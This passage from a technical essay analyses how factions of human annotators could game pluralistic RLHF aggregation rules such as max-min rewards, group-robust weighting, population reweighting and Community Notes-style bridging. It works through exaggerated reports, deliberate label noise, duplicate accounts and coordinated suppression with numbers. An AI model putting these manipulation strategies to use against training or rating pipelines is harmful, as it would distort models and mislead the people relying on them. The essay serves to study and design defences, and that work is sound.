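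Option A limits how far the smaller group can gain by exaggerating. If that group claims that C is worth less than 0.4, the two reported values of C add up to less than 1, and a coin toss between A and B appears better for the worst-off group. The policy then drops C, the compromise, and both groups get 0.5. Without A, the smaller group could claim that C was worthless and end up with 0.75. With A available, it gains most by reporting a value just above the threshold, which equals one minus the value that the larger group reports for C. A faction that slightly misjudges the other side's report can therefore lose more than it hoped to gain.

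The larger group can use the same strategy. If it reports C at 0.45 while the smaller group reports honestly, the two groups' results swap. The next table gives the smaller group's utility first in each cell.

| | Larger group honest | Larger group reports 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group honest | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.522, 0.652 |
| Smaller group reports 0.45 | 0.652, 0.522 | 0.500, 0.500 |

Game theorists call this pattern chicken. Each group does best to exaggerate if the other is honest, and to be honest if the other exaggerates. When both report 0.45, they get the coin toss, which is worse for both than the compromise they started with. If these two reports are the only options and neither group knows the other's plans, there is an equilibrium in which each exaggerates about 71% of the time. Both then exaggerate in about half of all cases, and each group gets 0.54 on average across all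 cases. A group that could credibly announce its false report first would do better, since the other group's best reply would be to report honestly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues take the minimum over individual annotators, but in the clustered version a faction has to move its whole group's reward model, which it can do without every member taking part. If 15 of the smaller group's 45 members answer as though C were worth 0.15, the group's average falls to about 0.45, and the 30 who answer truthfully share the benefit. But if 20 or more join in, the average drops to 0.4 or lower and the lie backfires, so this faction, unlike most, would have to avoid having too many participants as well as too few.

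As under averaging, annotators who exaggerate this much would be hard to spot. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest smaller group picks C over A in 65% of comparisons and B over C in 60%. To report C at 0.45, it picks C over A in 61% and B over C in 63%.

The example so far leaves out the drift penalty, which takes away most of the gain. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, honest reports give each group a utility of 0.579. If the smaller group reports C at 0.45, its utility falls slightly, to 0.578, and the larger group's falls to 0.511. When C looks only a little better than the others, the penalty spreads the policy over all three responses, so underrating C makes A more likely as well as B. The smaller group does best with a mild exaggeration, reporting C at about 0.53, but this raises its utility only to 0.587. A weaker penalty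 moves the results back towards those in the first table, so a developer who trains hard against the reward models gives annotators more reason to exaggerate.

### The zero-point problem

All these figures depend on the assumption that each group values its worst response at 0 and its best at 1. Comparisons cannot establish this, because they determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant.

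Suppose the developer's software subtracts 0.1 from all of the smaller group's rewards. This changes none of the predicted picks, but the policy now gives B 10% of the time. Subtracting 0.5 gives B half of the time, and subtracting 1 gives B always. Unlike exaggerating a report about C, lowering the baseline never backfires. A group with a low enough baseline gets exactly what it wants, even if all its members are honest and nobody intended to favour them.

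Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as zero. Wang and colleagues note that some methods subtract each group's lowest reward, while others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. They themselves use

$$r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}$$

They prove that this makes the ranges of any two groups' rewards overlap, so no group can have a lower reward than another on every response. When $\beta$ is small, the subtracted term is close to the group's highest reward, so the result is roughly how far a response falls short of the group's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare each person's welfare with what a random choice between the two options would give them.

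The kind of false answer that helps a group depends on which of these baselines is used. Suppose the smaller group keeps its ranking of the responses but changes how consistently it answers. More consistent answers widen the gaps between its fitted rewards, and less consistent answers narrow them. The table gives the group's true utility, without the drift penalty, under three choices of zero.

| Smaller group's reward gaps | Zero at its lowest reward | Zero at its average reward | Zero at its highest reward |
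|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubled | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

If the developer measures from the lowest reward, a group gains by seeming nearly indifferent. Even its best response then appears to benefit it little, so the rule keeps favouring it. Members can halve their reward gaps by answering about half of their comparisons at random, as a bored crowd worker might also do. If the developer measures from the highest reward, a group gains by answering more consistently, because every response other than its favourite then looks like a large loss. In this example, measuring from the average is by far the safest of the three, because the compromise is worth barely more than a random choice to either group, and exaggerating that small difference still leaves it small.

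Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of consistency altogether, but a group can still gain by lying about a single response. If the smaller group reports C at 0.45, its true utility rises to 0.635, compared with 0.652 in the original example.

*SharedRep-RLHF* includes a lemma that fits the first column of the table. Under this lemma, the worst-off group is the one with the flattest preferences, meaning the group whose ideal policy would spread its probability most evenly. The lemma can hold only with a fixed reward baseline, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

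A baseline can also make the outcome depend on responses that the policy would never produce. Suppose annotators also see D, a rude refusal to answer. The larger group dislikes it as much as B and values it at 0. The smaller group considers it much worse than any other response and values it at −1. If the developer measures from each group's lowest reward, the smaller group appears to get 1 from A, 2 from B and 1.6 from C. It seems so well served that the rule picks A every time, and its true utility drops from 0.6 to 0. The smaller group could have prevented this by hiding how much it disliked D.

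Measuring from the highest reward creates the opposite problem. Suppose the smaller group values a response E at 2 and the larger group values it at −5. As long as the reference model would produce E fairly often, every other response now counts as a large loss for the smaller group. The rule never gives E, because the larger group would lose too much, but it gives B every time as the least bad substitute. A faction could falsely claim to value E this highly, since the rule would never give it E.

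### Protection for small groups, or a veto

The argument for max-min starts from the way averaging disadvantages minorities. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* argues that a procedure is fair only if the developer's objective is constructed so that it does not systematically disadvantage any group, and that standard RLHF fails this requirement. Max-min ignores headcount, so it prevents the neglect that pooling produced at 10:1, provided that the minority group's reward model is accurate.

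If the population in the running example splits 99 to 1 instead of 55 to 45, a weighted average selects A, which is worth 1 to 99 people and 0 to the remaining person. Max-min selects C, the compromise, which is worth 0.6 to everyone. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs the last person's gain of 0.6 against the loss of 0.4 for each of the others. In contrast to max-min, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the sum of users' utilities as what a reward model should learn. By that standard, the compromise is simply worse, because it lowers average utility from 0.99 to 0.60.

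The objection to a veto is that one person or a tiny group can block a response that nearly everyone prefers. In the 99-to-1 case, A never appears even if the single dissenter reports honestly. If the dissenter lies and reports C at 0.45, the numbers are the same as in the 55-to-45 case. The dissenter gains 0.05 and each of the other 99 people loses 0.08, so their combined loss is about 150 times the gain. Under a 5% quantile, a faction needs about 5% of the annotators to block a response, whereas under max-min it only needs the developer to recognize it as a group.

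Wojtowicz and colleagues provide the closest evidence from real preferences. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between language model responses, then calculated the policies that maximize average welfare while keeping every individual above a chosen floor. Max-min is the limiting case, where the floor is as high as it can be for everyone at once. Average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, because accommodating them reduced welfare for everyone else.

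The choices came from people, but the policies existed only as calculations, and the study did not test whether anyone had answered strategically. The result should still worry defenders of max-min, because the burden fell where a faction would want it. Someone whose floor is hard to meet may have unusual values, may have answered carelessly, or may have overstated their objections to move the result. All three can produce the same estimated preferences, so a developer who lowers the floor for such people will sometimes be ignoring the minority that the rule was meant to protect.

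Some recent work treats max-min as one end of a range of aggregation rules. *Projection Optimization* (2025) makes it the extreme case of a family of rules with an adjustable exponent. *APPA* (2026) gives extra weight to groups whose past rewards were low, but doesn't let the lowest-reward group alone determine the outcome. A group that appears dissatisfied still gains weight under such a rule. But if weights depend on past rewards, the group would have to appear dissatisfied throughout training, so one batch of exaggerated answers would achieve less.

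## Worst-group training by loss: weight for groups that are hard to fit

A developer can also look for the worst-off group without estimating how satisfied anyone is. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) treats a group as badly off when the model predicts its comparisons badly. A group therefore gains weight by being hard to predict, either because training has neglected it or because its labels are inconsistent, rather than by appearing to get little from the policy, as under max-min over rewards.

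### From comparisons to group weights

The method builds on direct preference optimization. Running the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty backwards recovers the reward from the policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves a loss for the policy itself:

$$\ell(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

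Let $L_k(\pi)$ be the average of this loss over group $k$'s comparisons. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all labels, while the robust version minimizes the largest group loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_k L_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\pi)$$

The group weights $\alpha_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm updates the weights and the policy in turn:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and calculate its loss $\ell$ under the current policy.
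2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by $e^{\eta N \ell / N_k}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_k$ is the group's number and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the policy on the same comparison, with a step proportional to $\alpha_k N / N_k$.

The factor $N/N_k$ compensates for small groups coming up less often, so supplying more labels doesn't in itself raise a group's weight, but a higher loss does. Suppose one group's loss stays at 0.693 and another's at 0.325, and $\eta$ is 0.5, the value in the simulations by Ramesh and colleagues. The ratio of the first group's weight to the second's then grows by about 20% per round on average and reaches 100 after about 25 rounds.

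If both groups in the running example answer honestly with Bradley-Terry probabilities, they are equally hard to predict, so each gets a weight of 0.5 whether the population splits 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. The compromise, C, gets a reward about 0.09 higher than A and B. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the policy produces C about 77% of the time.

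That calculation assumes one policy for everyone. Ramesh and colleagues add the annotator's group to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. They prove that the optimal policy has the same form as without the worst-case rule. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each group would get its own best policy whatever the weights. The weights matter in practice because the groups share the model's parameters and a limited amount of training. If the developer leaves the group out of the prompt, the weights also determine whose preferences prevail when groups conflict.

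### Experiments and successors

The 2024 simulations used two groups, 300 comparisons and 20 runs. The groups differed in size (20% against 80%), in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. In the main tests, the robust method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. It also did better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, but only slightly when the groups differed in size alone. In some additional tests, a variant with a squared loss lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse responses for the worst-off group than ordinary training did, so predicting a group's labels better doesn't guarantee that the group gets better responses.

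Ramesh and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Over five runs, the squared-loss variant had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than its non-robust counterpart. The paper shows the improvement in charts but does not give its size. The two countries with the lowest accuracy at the start of this training gained weight, as intended. But using only each country's most popular answer removed the disagreement within countries, and no respondent had a reason to lie.

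Several later methods broaden the idea. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in preferences without naming any groups, and *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in labels, prompts and group weights together. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses a closely related objective that averages only over the annotators who favour a response least, or takes the worst case over safety labels. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires the reward model to perform about equally well for every demographic group. If one group answers at random, no model can predict its choices more than half of the time, so equal accuracy would mean predicting everyone else's choices badly too.

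### Label noise as a source of weight

Some loss is unavoidable. If a group picks one response with probability $p$, no model can bring its expected loss on that pair below

$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This floor is 0 for a perfectly consistent group, 0.325 if 10% of its labels are flipped at random, and 0.693 if all its labels are random. A neglected group loses its extra weight once the model has learned its preferences, but a noisy group can keep it permanently because its loss never falls far enough.

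People with mild preferences have a loss floor nearly as high as that of people who answer at random. In the running example, the honest groups' floors average about 0.635, compared with 0.693 for random answers. The rule can therefore give more weight to people with mild preferences than to people with firm views that the model has already learned.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and every group's loss is 0.693. If one policy serves everyone, any change to it raises the expected loss of a group that answers at random, so the worst-group loss is lowest when the policy learns nothing. This holds even if the random group makes up only 1% of annotators, provided the developer counts it as a group. If the prompt identifies the annotator's group, the policy can still learn the other groups' preferences, but their updates shrink as weight shifts to the random group.

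Experiments on simple classifiers show the same effect. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested group distributionally robust optimization, the general method that Ramesh and colleagues adapted. They used groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The method trained only on the mislabeled group, and the worst-group test loss was 0.35. An alternative that trains on whichever group's update most reduces the average loss across all groups lowered it to 0.25. In another test, a group with two of the 1,000 examples received half of the training weight.

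The alternative would stop a noisy group from dominating training. But it would also give little weight to an honest minority whose preferences conflict with everyone else's, because training on that minority raises the other groups' losses.

Robust methods that put extra weight on individual examples have the same weakness. In *DORO* (2021), flipping 20% of the labels barely affected ordinary training but made the robust methods unstable. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) found that as label noise increased, accuracy in every group quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust preference optimization.

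The proposed remedies suit accidental errors better than disagreement. DORO discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss, as *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. In preference data, those examples may be an honest minority's answers. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows extra weight only for examples that share a simple pattern. This excludes scattered errors, but membership in a named group is a simple pattern, so a group whose labels are all noisy could still receive extra weight.

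A developer can also limit the weights directly. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) includes an optional penalty on unequal weights, although its guarantees cover only a single artificial neuron. Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the worst-case weights with fixed ones. With two groups and an even mix of worst-case and equal fixed weights, neither group's weight can exceed 0.75, even if the model really has neglected that group.

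How often this problem arises among honest annotators depends on how the developer defines the groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. Groups based on age or nationality may therefore have similar floors, while clusters based on people's answers could put the inconsistent annotators together. Giving such a cluster more weight could also shift the model's values, because the less consistent annotators in the same data tended to rate content as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65).

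Coyne reads worst-group weighting as giving groups authority over the model rather than treating their labels as evidence. A noisy group deserves less weight if its labels are evidence. If the weight reflects authority instead, inconsistent labels are no reason to reduce a group's influence, but it's hard to see why they should increase it.

### What a faction could gain from noise

Random labels increase a faction's weight but don't show which answer it wants. To benefit from the extra weight, the faction has to answer consistently on its own issue and add noise to its labels on other issues.

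In an invented example, one policy serves both a faction and the other annotators. Half of each group's comparisons are between A and B. On these, the other annotators pick A 75% of the time, and an honest faction picks B 75% of the time. On the other half, everyone agrees which answer is better, and honest annotators pick it 90% of the time. The table gives the fitted preferences that minimize the larger of the two groups' losses.

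| Faction's answers | Faction's weight | Preference for B over A | Preference for the better answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 50% | 90% |
| Picks B 99% of the time, honest elsewhere | 0.34 | 50% | 90% |
| Random on everything | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Honest on B, random elsewhere | 0.70 | 60% | 62% |
| Honest on B, picks the better answer 70% of the time elsewhere | 0.72 | 61% | 76% |

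Exaggerating the preference for B worked under mixture weights but has no effect here, because the faction becomes easier to predict and its weight falls by just enough to cancel the gain. Answering everything at random gives the faction all the weight and stops the model from learning, but B does no better than if the faction had answered honestly. Answering only the other questions at random moves the model towards B. Mild carelessness works slightly better than pure noise and would be harder to distinguish from ordinary inattention.

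Policy training magnifies the small move from 50% to 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the policy would produce B more than 99.9% of the time. The same magnification makes the damage elsewhere hard to see, because even a 62% preference for the better answer makes the policy choose it almost always. With $\beta$ at 1, as in the simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, the output would stay close to the percentages in the table, and the faction would have to use a noticeably worse model.

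This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since the classifier experiments used random errors and nobody in them was trying to steer the outcome. The faction also needs the developer to recognize it as a group and the noise to stay unpredictable. A large model can memorize random labels, which pushes the training loss below the floor and removes the extra weight. Piratla and colleagues note that their noisy group kept the highest loss partly because their small classifier couldn't overfit.

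### Measuring regret instead of loss

One remedy is to subtract the best loss that each group could reach if the developer trained on that group alone:

$$\min_\pi \max_k \big[L_k(\pi) - L_k^*\big], \qquad L_k^* = \min_{\pi'} L_k(\pi')$$

A group's regret is its loss minus $L_k^*$. A group with purely random labels has an $L_k^*$ of 0.693, so it has no regret at the start of training and gets no weight until the policy moves away from the reference model.

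Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show the benefit with a small estimation problem. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must use one estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for both sources, and the loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, coin-flip source | Largest regret |
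|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, because the coin-flip source always has the higher loss. This choice lowers the coin-flip source's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant source's loss by 0.21. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses the same correction for groups of patients who have had different medical tests, because the groups with more tests can reach a lower loss. In preference optimization, the closest work is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024). Its method infers types of annotator from the comparisons, trains a model for each type, and then combines the models into one policy using a min-max regret criterion.

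In the invented case with the faction, using regret means the faction no longer gains from noise. If it answers at random elsewhere, the preference for B is 49%, slightly lower than the 50% under honest answers. But the faction can now gain by exaggerating. If it picks B 99% of the time, the preference for B rises to 66%, because a very consistent group could reach a loss near zero on its own, so any compromise gives it a large regret. Reward-based max-min has the same weakness when the developer measures from each group's highest reward. Noise also still harms everyone else by lowering the preference for the better answer elsewhere to 71%, because the criterion treats the faction's random answers as a sincere preference for an indifferent model.

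Agarwal and Zhang estimate a group's baseline, its best reachable loss, from the same data used for training, so a faction that changes its labels changes both terms of its regret. Even when a small group labels honestly, a flexible model trained only on its few comparisons can memorize them, which makes the baseline look close to zero. Regret is then almost the same as raw loss, so a noisy group again gets a high weight. Estimating the baseline on comparisons held out from training would avoid this, but a small group has few to spare.

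Regret can favour the wrong compromise even when the baseline is correct. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, option A gives the first of two populations a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0.9. Option B gives the first population very slightly more than 0.5 and the second only 0.4. Most people would choose B, but minimizing the largest regret selects A because of a third option, which gives the first population a loss of zero and the second a loss of 1. This option isn't chosen because its loss for the second population is too high, but it still sets the first population's baseline. Under max-min, a response that the rule would never give could set a baseline in the same way.

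## Deciding who counts and for how much

A developer can also limit a faction's influence before any training objective applies, by controlling who takes part and how much weight each person has. These controls address factions that inflate their numbers, but not annotators who exaggerate their answers.

### Counting people instead of labels

A developer can remove the advantage of labeling more pairs by dividing each annotator's loss by the number of comparisons that person made:

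$$\min_r \; \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D_i} -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$D_i$ is annotator $i$'s set of comparisons, and $n_i$ is its size. The same correction works for mixture weights. In the running example, the smaller group could then no longer defeat the compromise, C, by labeling twice as many pairs.

Annotators can still choose where to use their weight. Suppose each annotator has a total weight of 1, and 95 people spread their comparisons evenly over 20 topics while five label only one of them, cars. On cars, the 95 have a combined weight of 95/20, or 4.75, and the five have a weight of 5, so 5% of the annotators outweigh everyone else. To prevent this, the developer has to count people separately for each topic or decide which comparisons each annotator labels.

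Equal weights also make the data noisier, because someone who answered one question counts as much as someone who answered 500. A cap on labels per person is a compromise that lets diligent annotators contribute more, up to a limit. If everyone in the smaller group labels up to the cap and the larger group doesn't, C still wins with separate reward models as long as the cap is below 1.83 times the larger group's rate. With a pooled model and annotators who always pick what they prefer, B wins once the cap exceeds 1.22 times that rate.

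Some of the best data on how unevenly volunteers participate come from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were the most politically polarized, and active raters repeatedly rated notes on the same people's posts.

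When Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed. This measures how much the system depends on a few people, but not whether they acted in bad faith, since removing conscientious volunteers who had rated thousands of notes would have the same effect. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping individual activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight.

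In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, describe a milder safeguard that X already uses. Community Notes recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if the new score is too low, the note must collect more ratings.

### Identity checks and recruited samples

Limits per person work only if the developer can tell people apart. In the running example, the smaller group needs 38 duplicate accounts to make B beat the compromise under separate reward models, and 11 to win under pooling.

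X requires raters to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 per account per month. At that price, the smaller group in a pool of 10,000 annotators could win a majority with about 1,000 duplicate accounts for roughly $3,000 a month, which would deter a prankster but not an organization with a modest budget.

*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a stronger check. An issuer certifies that the holder is a real person to whom it has not already given a credential, and an online service can limit the number of accounts per credential. The guarantee covers only one issuer, so a developer who accepts credentials from five unconnected issuers may still admit the same person five times. In other schemes, participants vouch for people they know. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that friends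 can confirm that someone exists but can hardly know whether that person has a second identity online.

Even a perfect identity check would admit real supporters recruited by a faction. A developer can remove most of the advantage of recruiting them by drawing annotators at random from a population instead of accepting volunteers. Conitzer and colleagues recommend drawing on research into citizens' assemblies, whose organizers try to select a small group that represents the whole public. They also mention letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others, which would shift a faction's efforts from recruiting annotators to campaigning in elections.

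A random sample can still misrepresent the population for two reasons. First, small samples vary by chance. If the population splits 55 to 45, the smaller group has a majority in about 13% of random samples of 100 people, but in fewer than 0.1% of samples of 1,000. Second, people can decline the invitation. If 60% of the smaller group accept and only 40% of the larger group do, the smaller group makes up 55% of the annotators, which is enough for B to win under pooling without anyone breaking a rule.

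### Reweighting to population shares

Survey researchers correct such imbalances with weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the standard formula to annotators. Every annotator in category $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the category's share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the annotator pool. In their worked example, the population has equal numbers of two types of people, but two thirds of the annotators are of the first type. The weights are 0.75 for the first type and 1.5 for the second. Their method, PAIR, achieves the same ratio by copying every label from the second type once.

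The researchers tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half of whom were more inclined than the rest to call a tweet offensive. Training on an unbalanced pool of annotators made a classifier's predicted probabilities less accurate, and PAIR brought them close to those of a classifier trained on a balanced pool. F1 scores, which measure the quality of yes-or-no predictions, hardly changed in either case. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, PAIR didn't help across the full test set but showed some promise on ambiguous tweets.

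A developer of reward models should care more about the probabilities than about the F1 score, because policy training magnifies small gaps in predicted preference.

In the running example, suppose the smaller group doubles its labels and so supplies 90 of the 145 labels. The formula gives each of the larger group's labels a weight of 1.45 and each of the smaller group's a weight of 0.725, which restores the 55 to 45 split. With separate reward models and honest reports, C wins again. But the formula corrects only the weights, so the larger group can still make A win by understating the value of C.

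Reweighting also gives people an incentive to claim that they belong to an under-represented category. Official statistics can supply the population share $P_s$, but Eckman and colleagues note that the annotator share $S_s$ probably comes from the annotators' own reports. Suppose half the population is over 50, but only 20 of 100 annotators are. Each older annotator then has a weight of 2.5 and each younger one 0.625. If a faction of ten younger annotators falsely claims to be over 50, the older category appears to have 30 members, each with a weight of 1.67.

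| | Honest ages | Ten false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Faction's share of the total weight | 6% | 17% |
| Older annotators' share | 50% | 33% |
| Other younger annotators' share | 44% | 50% |

The faction takes its extra weight entirely from the people the developer wanted to help. The formula limits the damage because a category's total weight can never exceed its share of the population, but small categories are still easy targets. If a category makes up 2% of the population but only one of 1,000 annotators belongs to it, that person has a weight of 20, and a few false claims of membership would capture most of the category's influence. Capping individual weights would reduce the incentive to lie but leave the category under-represented. The PAIR simulations placed every annotator in the correct category, so they provide no evidence about how often people would lie.

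Categories based on opinion have a further problem, because no census records how many people want to ban cars. The developer would have to run a separate survey, which a faction could also try to influence.

### Inferring shares from the comparisons

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* avoids false claims of membership because it never asks who belongs to which group. It estimates how many people could have each response as their favourite. For each response $y_i$, it finds the worst result against any rival:

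$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ picks it over every other response. The share of such people therefore can't exceed $u_i$. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The next table applies the method to the running example, assuming that annotators always report a consistent ranking. In the last column, the smaller group falsely ranks C below A.

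| Response | Share who like it best | Upper limit $u_i$ | Policy, honest reports | Policy, false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.55 | 38% | 55% |
| B | 45% | 0.45 | 31% | 45% |
| C | 0% | 0.45 | 31% | 0% |

The lie raises B's share of the answers from 31% to 45%. It also removes C, so the smaller group's utility falls from about 0.50 to 0.45.

The paper proves a limit on how far a group with population share $w_k$ can raise its favourite, $y_k$. Lying can't increase $u_k$, because the members already pick $y_k$ every time. Nor can it push the limits for other responses below the shares of people who honestly like those responses best, and these shares add up to $1-w_k$. Therefore

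$$\pi(y_k) \;\le\; \frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

The middle expression is often much lower than the last. If a group of 10% has a favourite that everyone else ranks last, $u_k$ is 0.10 and the group can't get more than 10% of the answers. If the favourite wins 60% of comparisons against its strongest rival, the limit is 40%. The method therefore limits a group most when other people dislike its favourite.

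No rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always choose a response that beats each rival by majority vote. The paper therefore adds a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, simulated lying by a group raised the probability of its favourite film by 0.061 on average under standard RLHF, but by less than 0.001 with an intermediate setting. However, people preferred the fully proportional policy's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

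The guarantee for small groups is also weak when there are many responses. With ten responses, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share. When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic preferences among ten colours, the worst-served group got about 9% of its share. Direct preference optimization gave its worst-served group practically nothing.

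### Requiring agreement across camps

Community Notes takes a different approach, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the system's original name. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so a large camp can't get a note displayed through numbers alone. Raters choose "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0), and the algorithm predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

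$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is the rater's general leniency. The algorithm uses past ratings to learn $f_u$ and $f_n$, which place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints that usually corresponds to political left and right. If only one side likes a note, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for that support. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures support that shared viewpoint can't explain. X displays the note if $i_n$ exceeds about 0.40, though the full system has further checks.

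With the raters' positions fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The score is the line's height at the neutral point. Suppose the larger group in the running example sits at +1 and the smaller group at −1, and treat their values for the three responses as ratings. Ignoring the average, leniency and the algorithm's tendency to shrink its estimates, A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0.6. The scores would be the same if the groups split 95 to 5, so the larger group gains nothing from recruiting more people.

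However, a small group can block C. If the smaller group's average rating of C falls below 0.4, C's score drops below 0.5. When that group has 45 members, 16 of them have to rate C at 0 for this to happen. When it has only ten of the 100 annotators, four are enough. If an optional note is blocked, no note appears. But a language model has to respond in some way, so a developer using this rule would also have to decide what the model does when no answer wins support from both groups.

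Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, matching the number of ratings per person and per note to X's data. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes from one side of the political scale. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, X's algorithm displayed none of the notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. A share of 5% to 19% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the other raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate.

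Part of the reason was a filter that discards raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. It caught dishonest raters while they were rare, but a large enough bloc changed the verdicts and so passed the filter. The algorithm also left roughly a third or more of the helpful notes hidden even when all the raters were honest.

A real campaign appears to have been much smaller. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Conservative politicians. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts, and those notes disappeared more often than usual. This doesn't prove that the accounts caused the disappearances. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that once X displays a note, raters who share its viewpoint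 and raters who oppose it move further apart, which could result from coordination or from ordinary readers noticing a bad note.

A faction can also try to fake agreement between opposing camps. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so one group can build accounts that appear to belong to different camps and have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested this on copies of X's data and estimated that about a tenth of the notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, because a rating from one end of the viewpoint scale tilts the line the algorithm fits.

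The estimate leaves out X's other defences. X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and, according to Social Media Today, in effect treats them as a single user. X also asks selected contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. If each note's sample included 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. But this check can only hide notes, so it doesn't protect against suppression. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests a modified scoring rule against suppression, using real ratings and simulated attackers. The attacks moved the targeted notes' scores 8% to 39% less than under the original rule.

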